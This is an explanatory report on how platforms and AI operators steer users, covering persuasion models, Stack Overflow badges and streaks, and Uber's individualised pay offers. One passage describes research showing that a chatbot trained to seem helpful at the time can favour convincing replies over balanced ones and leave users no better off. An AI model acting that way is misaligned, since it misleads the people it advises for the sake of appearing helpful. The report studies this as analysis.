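# How operators of AI systems and platforms steer their users toward the operator's own goals

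## Operators, users and the tools of mechanism design

A company that runs an online marketplace, a social network, a ride-hailing service or a chatbot decides what its users see, what they pay or earn, and how easily they can leave. It can make these decisions to benefit users or to get them to do what makes the company money, and often one decision does some of both. Economists have studied this kind of influence for decades under the names mechanism design and information design, and have used models to work out fairly exactly when a company can gain from it and how much.

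An operator is the party that deploys a platform or an AI system and sets its rules. AI developers use the word more narrowly, to mean a business that builds a product on the developer's model. A user is anyone who acts on the platform or talks to the system, including drivers who accept trips and volunteers who answer questions as well as customers. Steering means choosing what to offer, tell or charge users so that they act in a way the operator prefers. The term is neutral and includes steering that most users welcome, such as a navigation app sending drivers around a traffic jam.

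Advertisers, sellers and other users, as well as the operator, can gain or lose from what one user does, and their gains are easy to mistake for that user's. In an example from *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026), a platform hides a product from some shoppers, and the seller responds by lowering its price. Total consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to about 0.134, but the shoppers who never saw the product are worse off.

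### Setting the rules: mechanism design

Mechanism design means choosing the rules and payoffs of an interaction so that people pursuing their own aims produce the outcome the designer prefers. Private information makes this hard. A seller does not know how much a buyer would pay, and a ride-hailing company does not know how much a driver values a free evening. Their answers would be unreliable if asked, because the buyer gains by naming a low figure and the driver by naming a high one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Bids and taps on "accept trip" are both messages in this sense.

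The designer starts with an objective, which may be one seller's profit or the welfare of everyone involved, and the same mathematics applies to either. Two conditions limit what the designer can achieve. Incentive compatibility requires that it be in each participant's own interest to report private information truthfully. The participation constraint requires that each participant expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.

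A designer can choose from endlessly many possible rules, but a result called the revelation principle makes the search manageable. The designer can replace any set of rules with a scheme that asks each person for her private information and then makes the move she would have made under the original rules. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would only get her a move she could have made under those rules and chose not to. So whatever a designer can achieve with any rules, it can also achieve with a scheme that people answer honestly, and an economist who finds the best such scheme has found the best the designer can do.

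The Academy's plain-language companion, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), applies these ideas to the sale of a piano. Erika owns it, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Erika's is 0.4. Ideally Peter would get the piano whenever he values it above 0.4. But if Erika can name one take-it-or-leave-it price, her best choice is 0.7, and Peter buys only three times in ten. On average, Erika gets half of the possible gains from trade and Peter gets a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because Peter doesn't buy when he values the piano between 0.4 and 0.7.

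If Peter names the price instead, he has the advantage. They could also both write down a price and trade at the midpoint if Peter's is higher. Even then, in the best outcome the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme both join voluntarily captures every gain from trade. The rules determine how the money is divided, and whoever picks them has a stake in the division. The Academy writes that one should expect the choice to "reflect the interests of the designer".

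### Choosing what people learn: information design

Peter earns his quarter because only he knows his own valuation. On many platforms, however, the operator knows more than the user. It knows, for example, how long a trip will take or how many earlier buyers returned a jacket.

In information design, a designer chooses what people learn, without changing their payoffs, so that they act as the designer prefers. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat this as a special case of mechanism design in which the designer cannot directly change outcomes or force anyone to act, and can only commit in advance to a rule for sending messages. A condition they call obedience replaces truthful reporting. It requires that anyone who receives a recommendation, and works out what it implies given the rule, wants to follow it. The designer needs no messages other than recommendations, because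 each message leads to some action and can be replaced by a recommendation to take that action.

Much of the later work builds on *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which examines whether a sender can benefit from informing a receiver who is fully rational and knows the sender's goal. The sender cannot lie or pay the receiver, and chooses only what evidence to produce, like a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run before facing a judge. The sender can still benefit, roughly whenever the receiver would not do what the sender wants by default and some evidence could change her mind. Favorable evidence leads her to act, while unfavorable evidence leaves the sender no worse off because she would not have acted anyway.

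An operator often holds both tools. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, study a seller who sets the menu and the prices and also decides how much buyers learn about their own tastes. They prove that such a seller always earns the most by withholding some of that information. For example, suppose half the buyers value a product at 10 and half at 6. If buyers know which group they belong to, the seller's best single price is 6, and buyers gain 2 on average. If none of them know, each expects the product to be worth 8, so the seller charges 8. Half the buyers then gain 2 and half lose 2, so the average gain is zero.

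### The instruments

Operators can use rewards, prices and obstacles to leaving to change what an action is worth to the user. Rewards are the most visible instrument, such as points, badges or a bonus for the tenth trip. Prices include both what the operator charges and what it pays out, and the two need not move together. Obstacles to leaving, such as an extra screen, a cancellation line that opens only on weekdays or a message that makes leaving awkward, work much like a fee, but they take time and cause irritation.

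An operator can influence a user's beliefs by choosing what to disclose. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, give the examples of a ride-hailing company that decides how much to tell a driver about a trip before she accepts it, and a marketplace that puts the same label on products of different quality. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, point to the layout of Amazon's product pages, which limits the length of titles, allows up to five bullet points for key features and includes a short AI-written summary of the reviews. Choices like these affect which pages people open, which matters to a company that earns money per click, and then what they buy.

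Ranking changes users' payoffs and beliefs at the same time. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026), a platform decides which of two products a shopper sees first. If she takes the first one, she avoids further search, and she may also learn something from its position about whether it suits her. On a social network, ranking determines whose posts users see. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) analyses a platform that cannot alter posts but can raise or lower its users' collective participation in, say, a political campaign by choosing whose posts circulate. Posts contain information about the world and about the sort of person who wrote them, and users who want to act like those around them respond to both.

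The wording of a chatbot's replies is the newest instrument on the list. A chatbot composes each answer for one person, and both the developer who trains it and the operator who writes its instructions influence what it tends to say. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models such a system as an adviser whose objective the user does not control. The adviser's score depends on the conversation and the facts, not on what happens to the user afterwards. If the score measures how helpful the advice seems at the time, training will favour replies that are convincing or that propose something new over balanced ones. The paper constructs a case in which a rational user gains nothing from the adviser, even though everything it tells her is accurate. No one in that case earns a commission, so a chatbot's advice can fail to help the user even when the operator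 has nothing to sell.

### How an operator learns what works

To use any of these instruments well, an operator has to predict how users will respond. It starts with its logs, which record what each user saw and what she did next. Chitiva and Hernández assume that a platform can infer a user's political leaning from her account settings, declared interests and past activity. Boleslavsky and colleagues distinguish lasting facts, such as whether a product fits a user, which past behaviour reveals, from temporary states, such as how tired or hurried she is this evening, which the platform can hardly observe. Feng and colleagues add that an operator can estimate the usual payoff from an option by pooling many users' past outcomes, but can learn how responsive one user is only from her own choices, which may be few.

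Logs can also be misleading. If a company sends discounts to customers who look ready to quit, those customers may leave more often than the rest even though the discount kept some of them. A randomised test avoids this problem. The operator randomly assigns users to two versions, so the groups should otherwise be similar, and compares the average results. Suppose 100,000 users see a product with a badge and 5.6% buy it, while another 100,000 see it without the badge and 5.0% buy it. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 percentage points, so the badge almost certainly raised sales.

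Such a test can mislead the operator in two ways. First, it measures only what the operator records. A purchase is recorded within seconds, but a disappointed buyer may never return the product or complain. Second, it measures how users behave before they have learned that anything changed. In the model of Boleslavsky and colleagues, a shopper who cannot see the algorithm interprets the top position as she did before, even after the platform has quietly changed what earns it. A short test will therefore tend to make a more aggressive policy look better than it is, because users still have the trust they formed under the old one.

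### A commission on every sale

The persuasion model of Kamenica and Gentzkow can describe steering, with the operator as the sender and the user as the receiver. Suppose a product suits any given user with probability 0.3. Buying it gives her +1 if it suits her and −1 if it does not, after accounting for the price, and not buying gives her 0. The operator earns the same commission on every sale and knows from its data whom the product suits. The user knows only the probability. Without further information she does not buy, because buying would give her 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

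Among 1,000 such users, the product suits 300. If the operator tells everyone the truth, those 300 buy and gain 1 each, so average user surplus is 0.3. User surplus is what a user gains from an interaction compared with a stated alternative, here not taking part.

The operator can sell more by recommending the product to all 300 good matches and to some of the 700 bad ones. Let b be the share of bad matches who get the recommendation. A user who receives a recommendation, and knows the policy, puts the probability that the product suits her at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b). She buys if this is at least one half, which means b can be at most 3/7. At b = 3/7, the operator recommends the product to 300 good matches and 300 bad ones, and all 600 buy. Half of them gain 1 and half lose 1, so average user surplus is 0.

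No policy can sell more to users who understand it. Such buyers must include at least as many good matches as bad, and there are only 300 good matches, so at most 600 users will buy. A user who hears "not for you" can be certain it is true. One who hears "recommended" is exactly indifferent between buying and not buying, because if she still preferred buying, the operator could recommend the product to another bad match without losing sales.

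| Policy | Users who buy | Average user surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.3 |
| Recommend good matches and 3/7 of bad ones, to users who know the policy | 60% | 0 |
| Recommend always, to users who believe it | 100% | −0.4 |

Whether steering at 3/7 harms users depends on the baseline. The average user loses nothing compared with having no platform, so the participation constraint holds, but she loses 0.3, the entire value of the information, compared with full disclosure. Even with an average loss of zero, 300 people own something that does not suit them. The operator may also gain much less than users forgo. If the commission is worth 0.1, the extra 300 sales bring the operator 30, while users forgo 300 relative to full disclosure. The seller profits from those sales as well, so the total depends on its margin. These calculations do not settle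 whether the steering is manipulation in the moral sense.

The zero doesn't depend on the numbers in this example either. Sato and Shirakawa study shoppers who open product pages one at a time, with a search cost for each, and a platform that earns money from the visits. They find that the platform always has an optimal policy that leaves shoppers no better off than if they had learned nothing. Under a symmetry assumption, this holds even when the platform also earns sales commissions. Competition between sellers can weaken the result, because lower prices may make up for the poorer information.

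Users keep more of the benefit when they have better alternatives. If a rival site offers them 0.1 on average, the operator must match that to keep them, so it can recommend only 200 bad matches and sells to 500 people. It loses another 100 sales for each further 0.1 the rival offers, until at 0.3 it has to tell the whole truth. Independent information also helps users. Bergemann and Morris show that people who already know more are harder to steer, though weak knowledge may change nothing. In the commission example, a review that is right nine times in ten cuts sales to 400 and leaves users with 0.2, even if the operator can see each user's review. If the review is right less than seven times in ten, the operator still makes 600 sales, because the review would not persuade anyone to buy by itself.

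All of this protection depends on users understanding the policy. A naive user trusts a recommendation without allowing for the operator's interest in it. If all users are naive, the operator recommends the product to everyone, everyone buys, and the average user loses 0.4. Each user expected to gain by taking part, so the participation constraint was met by her own estimate but did not protect her. An operator with detailed data could go further and recommend to each user the product she will overrate (mistake-based steering) rather than the one that is good for her (value-based steering).

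Real populations include both naive and informed users. Suppose the operator cannot tell them apart and must treat them alike. If it always recommends, only the naive users buy, whereas under the 3/7 policy 60% of all users buy. So the operator gains from always recommending only if more than 60% of its users are naive. Below that share, the informed users protect the naive ones, but only while the operator cannot tell the two groups apart.

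Imperfect reasoning can also help users, because an operator has reason to be more honest with hesitant users, though less honest with credulous ones. Feng and colleagues consider people who understand the policy but choose with some noise. These users are more likely to buy the more they expect to gain, and they buy half the time when they are indifferent. The 3/7 policy does badly with them because everyone who gets a recommendation is indifferent, so about half don't buy. The operator does better by recommending fewer bad matches. For one plausible amount of noise (a purchase probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10g)) when the expected gain is g), its best policy in the commission example recommends about 180 bad matches, compared with 300 under the 3/7 policy. Roughly 44% of users then buy, and they keep 0.11 on average. Feng and colleagues prove that a suitably cautious policy of this kind secures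 at least 89.96% of what the operator could earn if it knew exactly how noisy its users were, while the policy built for perfect reasoners may secure only half.

The 3/7 policy also depends on the operator sticking to it. Once users trust its recommendations, the operator could recommend the product to the other 400 as well and collect the extra commissions. Users who expected this would ignore every recommendation, and sales would fall to zero. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) notes that a receiver can hardly monitor whether a sender keeps to its announced policy, and may therefore refuse to follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow list circumstances that make commitment believable, including legal duties, contracts, reputation and results that outsiders can verify.

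Boleslavsky and colleagues find that requiring operators to explain their algorithms can help or harm users. When shoppers do not understand the ranking, the platform's preferred outcome is to always put the more profitable product first, so its position tells them nothing. When they do understand it, the platform can use the ranking to persuade. Shoppers who start out moderately hopeful about the profitable product benefit, because first place becomes a sign that it suits them. When shoppers start out doubtful, the platform makes first place a sign of poor fit to keep them searching, and a shopper with no time to search ends up with a product that probably does not suit her. If the platform can send recommendations separately from the ranking, and it is the recommendation algorithm that shoppers understand, even the hopeful ones no longer benefit.

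### Questions to ask of any case

Judging a real case of steering requires knowing the operator's goal, which may be sales, hours of work, time on the site or renewals, and the instrument it uses to pursue that goal. Users' knowledge of the policy matters just as much, since in the commission example it makes the difference between a surplus of 0 and one of −0.4. Users' response to the instrument has to be measured against similar users who were not exposed to it, because people on a busy platform may have been active users already.

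The next question is who gained, and compared with what alternative: no platform, the same platform with full disclosure, or last year's version of it. The answer must include sellers, advertisers and other users, because an operator's extra income need not come from the user. In *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026), a platform changes the mix of products that shoppers encounter and collects more in commissions, while consumer surplus and the number of consumers who take part do not change.

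## Badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. The company that runs it needs users to write answers and to do duller jobs, such as tidying up other users' posts and voting on them so that readers can find the good ones. It encourages this work with badges, small marks that appear beside a user's name. Stack Overflow (2021) counts 95 badges, describes the system as a "dusting of gamification" inspired by Xbox 360 achievements, and says that every badge serves to encourage behaviour that helps people share knowledge. The rules for earning badges are public, and users can look up how many votes or edits they still need.

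Badges are about the simplest way to steer users. The operator hides nothing and pays users nothing, so any change in their behavior must come from the promise of a symbolic reward.

### How a badge pulls on a user

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) began the formal study of how badges steer users. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses an action from a short list, such as asking, answering or voting. The list also includes a "life-action" for everything she does away from the site. Spending more time on the site is therefore the same kind of change as switching from answering to voting, because both shift probability from one action to another.

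Left alone, the user draws each action from her preferred mix, p. She can choose a different mix, x, at a cost equal to the squared distance between x and p. A badge gives her a value V in every step after she earns it. After each step she stays with probability θ and otherwise leaves for good, so a distant badge attracts her less than a near one. Her utility at any point is

U = value of badges held + θ × (expected U after the next action) − (squared distance between x and p)

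and she picks x to make it as large as possible. The calculation looks circular, because the utility of each position depends on the next one. But once she has the badge there is nothing left to work for, so she returns to p. That settles the utility at the threshold, and the earlier positions follow by working backwards one action at a time.

For example, take a site where the only action is voting, and a user who votes in 20% of her steps. Let θ = 0.9 and V = 0.1, so that holding the badge is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. If she votes with probability x, the life-action loses exactly what voting gains, and the squared distance is 2(x − 0.2)². With n votes still to go,

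U(n) = [0.9 · x · U(n − 1) − 2(x − 0.2)²] / [1 − 0.9(1 − x)], with U(0) = 1.

| Votes still needed | Chosen probability of voting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.235 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.68 |
| 0 (badge earned) | 0.200 | 1.00 |

She tries harder as the badge gets closer because each vote gains her more. The last vote lifts her utility by 0.32, while the third from last lifts it by only about 0.15. After the award a further vote gains her nothing, and she drops straight back to 20%. The overall effect is modest. If she stuck to her habits from three votes out, she would have a 27% chance of ever holding the badge, and steering raises that to 33%. So even though every user in this example responds to the badge, about four in five of those who get it would have got it anyway. (Ride-hailing companies use the same structure, with money, when they promise drivers a bonus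 for a set number of trips.)

### The evidence from votes

Anderson and colleagues compared the model with activity on Stack Overflow from its launch in July 2008 to the end of 2010, concentrating on two badges. Civic Duty goes to anyone who votes 300 times. Electorate requires 600 votes on questions and a minimum share of votes that are on questions, which nearly everyone who reaches 600 meets. For each badge, they took all the earners who were active for at least 60 days both before and after the award, aligned their histories with the award on day 0, and averaged them.

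Users cast substantially more of the votes a badge rewards in the days before they earned it, then returned almost immediately to near their usual level. Their asking and answering hardly changed, so the extra voting mostly took up time they would otherwise have spent away from the site. Votes on answers, which do not count towards the 600 question votes required for the Electorate badge, dipped just before users earned it, which suggests some users were also replacing answer votes with question votes.

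In another test, they used vote counts instead of dates. For each combination of question votes and answer votes, they calculated how often the next vote went to a question and subtracted the share expected from users' past mix of votes. The difference was small far from the threshold of 600 question votes, grew as users approached it, and turned negative once they had passed it.

All of this fits the model. But Anderson and colleagues did not estimate V or θ from the data, so only the direction of the effects can be compared with the model, not their size.

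### Where to put the threshold

An operator that accepts the model can use it to design badges. Anderson and colleagues call this the badge placement problem. The designer has a fixed number of badges and must decide where to set their thresholds to encourage the mix of actions it wants from users as a whole. A badge stops motivating a user once she earns it, which is a reason to set the threshold high. But a user who will probably leave before reaching the threshold has little reason to try.

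In the simulations, the best threshold for a badge is far higher than the number of times a user would otherwise take the action. With θ = 0.99, a user lasts 100 steps on average. If she prefers to spend 5% of them on some action, she will take it about five times without a badge, but the best threshold for steering her is 75. When two badges reward the same action, the designer does best to give them roughly equal value and set the second threshold at about twice the first. Stack Overflow's voting badges, at 300 and 600 votes, roughly follow this pattern, while its editing badges, at 80 and 500 edits, do not. Badges also add most to actions that users would rarely take otherwise.

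A designer cannot use badges to produce every desired mix of user actions. In one simulation, two badges could produce 5% of one action and 70% of another, or 15% and 50%, but no placement of the badges produced 10% and 60%.

The advice to set a high threshold for a badge depends heavily on V, the value a user places on the badge. Someone who would naturally take an action five times will work towards 75 only if she cares a great deal about the badge, and the simulations assume that she does.

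### Phantom steering

Most real users don't seem to care much about badges, according to *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2022). The paper first describes a statistical problem with aligning users' histories by the date they earned a badge. Suppose a user ignores badges. She casts 2 votes on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth, an average of 3.8 a day. More than half of her votes fall on busy days, so her 600th vote, which earns her the badge, will more likely than not fall on one too. On average, she casts about 11.5 votes on the day she earns it, three times her daily average. A graph centred on that day will show a spike that has nothing to do with the badge.

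Hoernle and colleagues prove this in general. If a user's daily counts are independent draws with mean m and variance s², her expected count on the day she earns the badge approaches m + s²/m as the badge's threshold grows.

Phantom steering cannot explain everything in the earlier data. If a user's activity on one day is independent of activity on other days, it inflates only the award day. If busy days come in runs, it also inflates the neighbouring days, but about equally on both sides, whereas observed voting rose before the award and fell after it. The shift towards question votes near 600 does not depend on dates. But the height of the spike is no longer a good measure of the badge's effect, and an average curve can show a change even when most users did nothing different.

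Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model to the daily votes of 5,701 users who earned the Electorate badge, using data from January 2017 to April 2019. The model allows each user a different habitual rate of voting and tests whether their record fits habit alone better than habit plus extra effort before the award and less afterwards. It classified 63.2% of the users as not steered. Another 19.8% cast more votes per day as the award approached and then continued at a steady rate. A further 13.5% increased both their votes per day and the number of days on which they voted, then nearly stopped once they had the badge. Fewer users responded to reputation thresholds, which unlock privileges such as editing posts without review. About 96% of users who passed 1,000 points showed no steering. In a survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, while 87% said they wanted to increase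 their own knowledge.

The percentages depend on the model. In the conference version, Hoernle and colleagues (2020) let the strength of each user's response vary continuously, and classified 41.8% of users as not steered, 20.9% as strongly steered, and the rest as in between. Both versions measure changes around the time of the award, so they would miss a user who votes slightly more all year because of a distant badge.

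*Determining Impact of Social Media Badges through Joint Clustering of Temporal Traces* (2017) used other methods and found that many users earn badges by chance. Badges could still steer a minority of users, as in the worked example, where most earners would have earned the badge by habit anyway. A minority can have a large effect on a site like this. Hoernle and colleagues report in the 2020 version that Electorate earners are 0.18% of voters but cast 38.4% of the votes.

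### Who responds

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020) tested for phantom steering, in which a spike in activity comes purely from lining up users' histories at a badge's threshold. They redrew the Electorate graph as if the threshold were 500, 590 or 610 votes instead of 600. A phantom spike should look much the same at any threshold. At 610, the spike was noticeably lower and voting began to decline before the cut-off, as one would expect if people vote less after passing the real threshold.

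They also sorted users by how often they edit and how much they do on the days they edit. Using the method of Hoernle and colleagues, they estimated that about 38% of medium-activity users respond to badges but only about 12% of high-activity users do, which suggests that most of the busiest contributors would do the work without badges.

Their other main finding is less secure. The busiest group kept editing at a high rate for weeks after the badge for 80 edits, and Yanovsky and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the badge encourages long-term activity. But they seem to have sorted users by their activity over their whole history, including the period after the badge, and the groups were nearly indistinguishable a month before it. Sorting this way would put people who kept editing in the busiest group whether or not the badge affected them. If the badge does encourage long-term activity,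 there is a case for lower thresholds, so that more people reach the first badge, and for a smaller gap than the one between 80 and 500 edits. The placement simulations led to roughly the opposite advice.

### Badges that arrived late

None of these studies can compare users who could earn a badge with similar users who could not. *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges* (Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2017) gets closer by looking at three badges that Stack Overflow added in 2010, when users could already do what the badges reward. Users earn Tag Editor the first time they edit a page that explains one of the site's topic labels. They earn Investor for their first bounty on somebody else's question and Promoter for their first bounty on their own. A user who sets a bounty offers some of their own reputation points to whoever answers the question well.

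Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez measured how quickly eligible users took each action before and after Stack Overflow introduced a badge for it. They repeated the calculation for many dates on which no badge was introduced, to see how large a change ordinary fluctuations produce. Phantom steering cannot create the effect, because they compared behavior around the date the badge was introduced, not the dates on which users earned it.

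The Tag Editor and Investor badges were each followed by a more than fourfold rise in the rate of first-time actions. The Promoter badge had no significant effect, probably because people who put a bounty on their own question already want the answer. Tag Editor also had more effect where users had less reason to act without a badge. The rate at which users created pages rose about tenfold for the less popular half of topics, whose pages help few readers, and did not change for the most popular 1%.

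The fourfold figure may somewhat overstate the badge's effect. Topic pages were new when the badge was introduced, so part of the increase may have come from users discovering them. The faster growth in pages was also temporary, perhaps because users soon covered the topics that seemed worth the effort. Still, the pattern across the three badges fits the model's prediction that badges add most where people have little other reason to act. This pattern is the best evidence that the badges had any effect.

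### Upvotes, awards and streaks

In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested another small reward, the upvote. Between June and October 2022, they anonymously upvoted randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, and compared users who received these upvotes with users who didn't, 22,856 in total. An upvote brings 10 reputation points, and the median user had 15. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the upvoted users had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, and 18.4% had answered someone else's, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

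The effect on answering persisted after twelve weeks. A substantial part of it came through the site's ranking, because an upvote makes a question more visible, which attracts answers, and people who receive help seem more willing to give it. The upvote came as a surprise, so these users had no target to work toward. A reward can therefore increase contributions without producing any rise before a threshold, and the phantom-steering analysis would miss this kind of effect.

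Results from the discussion site Reddit are less clear. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), awards from human accounts that gave a moral reason for the praise increased contributions, while awards that a bot gave at random reduced engagement. Neither result is firm, given the experiment's nine conditions. The first has a p-value of 0.042, and the second is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

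Streak counters seem to have a stronger effect. A streak is the number of consecutive days on which a user has done something, and it resets to zero when she misses a day. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, displayed streaks on users' profiles until May 2016, when it removed them without notice. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, followed 433,138 developers across the change. Many abandoned long streaks. Weekend activity fell relative to weekdays, and days with exactly one contribution became less common. Some developers had apparently been working on their days off, or making token contributions, to keep their streaks going.

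Streaks can also motivate people when the reward is money. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* (Mehr, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments with 4,493 people, who persisted longer when pay rose with each consecutive task than when it was higher but constant. An operator can therefore get more work for less money. Harvard Business Review's *To Motivate Workers, Reward Them for "Streaks"* (2025) adds that participants, including some in a simulated food-delivery job, took fewer breaks when a break reset their bonus.

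### Who gains

It is hard to argue that Stack Overflow's badges harm the users who earn them. In the model, a user cannot lose from a badge, because she is free to ignore it and changes her behaviour only when she values the badge more than the effort. In the worked example, a user three votes from the threshold has a utility of 0.30, compared with 0 if there were no badge, so the participation constraint is easily met. This assumes that she knows how much she will enjoy having the badge, but the rules don't mislead her about that. The large share of users who don't change their behaviour also suggests that the pressure is light.

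That argument is weaker for streaks, because a user can lose a streak but not a badge. Once she has built up a streak, the prospect of losing it discourages her from leaving. *The ABC of digital health* (2026) describes how the meditation app Headspace resets its count to zero after a missed day, which makes giving up feel like a loss. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge found that people come to treat the streak as a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. They also found that people are less likely to continue the activity once they know their streak has ended, so a broken streak may leave a user worse off than if the app had never counted.

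Badges also benefit other people. Readers of Stack Overflow get tidier posts, and after the Investor badge appeared, questions with a bounty from someone other than the asker received their first answer sooner. But readers may also lose a little, because votes cast without much thought are a poorer guide to quality. Anderson and colleagues found that users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than afterwards, perhaps because some were upvoting carelessly to reach the required 600 votes.

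The company gets all this work in exchange for a badge that costs it almost nothing to issue. Other businesses benefit too. Wachs and colleagues note that the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection for training language models. Volunteers who edited posts for a badge got the badge they were promised, but the rules did not mention this use of their work. Contributions had been declining for years, and the decline has sped up since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

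## Pay offers to Uber drivers

Uber needs a driver nearby within minutes of a request, but it cannot order drivers to be there because they decide when to log on, where to wait and which trips to accept. If a concert ends at eleven and most drivers have gone home, Uber can bring them back only by changing what they expect to earn.

Uber also has a reason to want more drivers on the road than it has trips for. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Uber's pay in the UK, explains that the company pays drivers for the journey to the passenger and the trip itself, but not for waiting between trips. (In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged on and available.) Passengers get a car sooner when many drivers are waiting, and this costs Uber almost nothing because waiting drivers use their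 own fuel and time.

### Surge pay and trip bonuses

Surge pay is a temporary rise in price in areas where passengers' requests outnumber the available drivers. In Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, Uber says the higher price brings more drivers to the area and leads some passengers to wait until it comes down.

Higher fares attract drivers but deter passengers, so surge pay works badly where passengers are very sensitive to price. Drivers also have to guess how long a surge will last. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, told Swissinfo in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* (2026) that the high prices had often gone by the time he reached the area. This could happen without deception, because the drivers who respond to a shortage end it. But Uber can forecast far better than any individual driver how many will respond.

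A trip bonus pays a lump sum for completing a set number of trips in a given period. Like a badge, it motivates people more as they get close to the threshold. Suppose a company offers £50 for 50 trips (these figures are invented). That averages £1 a trip, but a driver who has done 45 trips earns an extra £10 for each of the next five if she completes them all. She will turn down a rival app that pays £3 more per trip, because switching for those five trips would gain her £15 and cost her the £50 bonus. If she falls ill after 49 trips, she gets no bonus. In his comments on *Driving the Drivers*, a study of driver pay, the economist Nick Buchholz (2024) lists such bonuses among the sources of a platform's power over its workers, because they make it costly to switch.

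### Upfront offers

Uber added surge pay and bonuses to a simple formula. In the UK, it based the fare on a trip's time and distance and kept a fixed 20%, later 25%. Drivers could check the calculation themselves, and they earned more whenever Uber charged a passenger more.

Under upfront pricing, Uber calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) describes how Uber introduced the system in the United States. Uber brought it to London in February 2023, and according to drivers it covered the whole UK by that summer. Binns and colleagues, who call it dynamic pricing, list some of the inputs, such as the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not disclosed the others. The share of the passenger's payment that Uber keeps,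 known as the take rate, now varies from trip to trip.

The driver has a few seconds to accept an offer. She sees what Uber will pay her but not what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids her to ask. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing UK drivers their average take rate for the week, but it still does not show the rate for each trip.

Uber has not published the algorithm that sets the offers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber must at least explain which factors it uses to decide pay and how it weights them. Eurofound reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) that the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information drivers need to understand such decisions.

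### What it is worth to know a driver's minimum

Separating pay from fares lets a platform look for the lowest pay a driver will accept. In an invented example, a passenger will pay £15 for a trip, and drivers' lowest acceptable pay is spread evenly from £6 to £12. The platform makes one driver an offer, and if she refuses, the trip does not happen.

If the platform knows only the spread, it has to make every driver the same offer, w. A share (w − 6)/6 of drivers will accept, and the platform keeps 15 − w each time, so its average earnings per request are

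(15 − w)(w − 6)/6

The platform's best offer is £10.50, halfway between £6 and £15. Three-quarters of drivers accept it. Per request, the platform makes about £3.38 and drivers gain about £1.69 over their minimum. The other quarter of drivers decline and those trips are lost, although all of those drivers would have worked for less than the passenger was paying.

If the platform could predict exactly the lowest pay each driver would accept, it would offer that amount. Every trip would happen, the platform would make £6 per request, and drivers would gain nothing. Their participation constraint would still hold, because no driver would be worse off than if they had refused.

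A rough prediction is more realistic. Suppose the platform can tell only whether a driver's minimum is above or below £9. Its best offers are then £12 to the drivers above £9 and £9 to those below, and everyone accepts.

| What the platform can predict | Offer | Trips that happen | Platform's gain per request | Drivers' gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | £10.50 | 75% | £3.38 | £1.69 |
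| Whether her minimum is above or below £9 | £9 or £12 | 100% | £4.50 | £1.50 |
| Her exact minimum | £6 to £12 | 100% | £6.00 | £0 |

With the rough prediction, the platform makes a third more per request, yet it could truthfully announce that the average payment for a completed trip is still £10.50 and its average take rate is still 30%. Drivers who would work for less than £9, who are likely to include those who most need the money, get £1.50 less per trip than before.

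A platform can also lower pay without knowing anything about individual drivers. Suppose a second driver is waiting nearby and gets the same offer if the first refuses. The platform's most profitable single offer drops from £10.50 to about £9.40, because a refusal is less likely to lose the trip. The platform now makes about £4.55 per request, and the two drivers together gain about £1.38. So a fall in pay after a change of algorithm does not prove that the platform has begun to set pay individually, since it may have more drivers waiting.

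### What Uber says about individual pay

Uber has repeatedly denied that it tailors pay to individual drivers. In a January 2023 statement quoted by Computer Weekly, it said that it does not set individual drivers' fares at the lowest amount they seem willing to accept, and does not consider their acceptance rate, total earnings or past trips. Uber also said it was "categorically false" that the algorithm used personal data or profiling to set fares.

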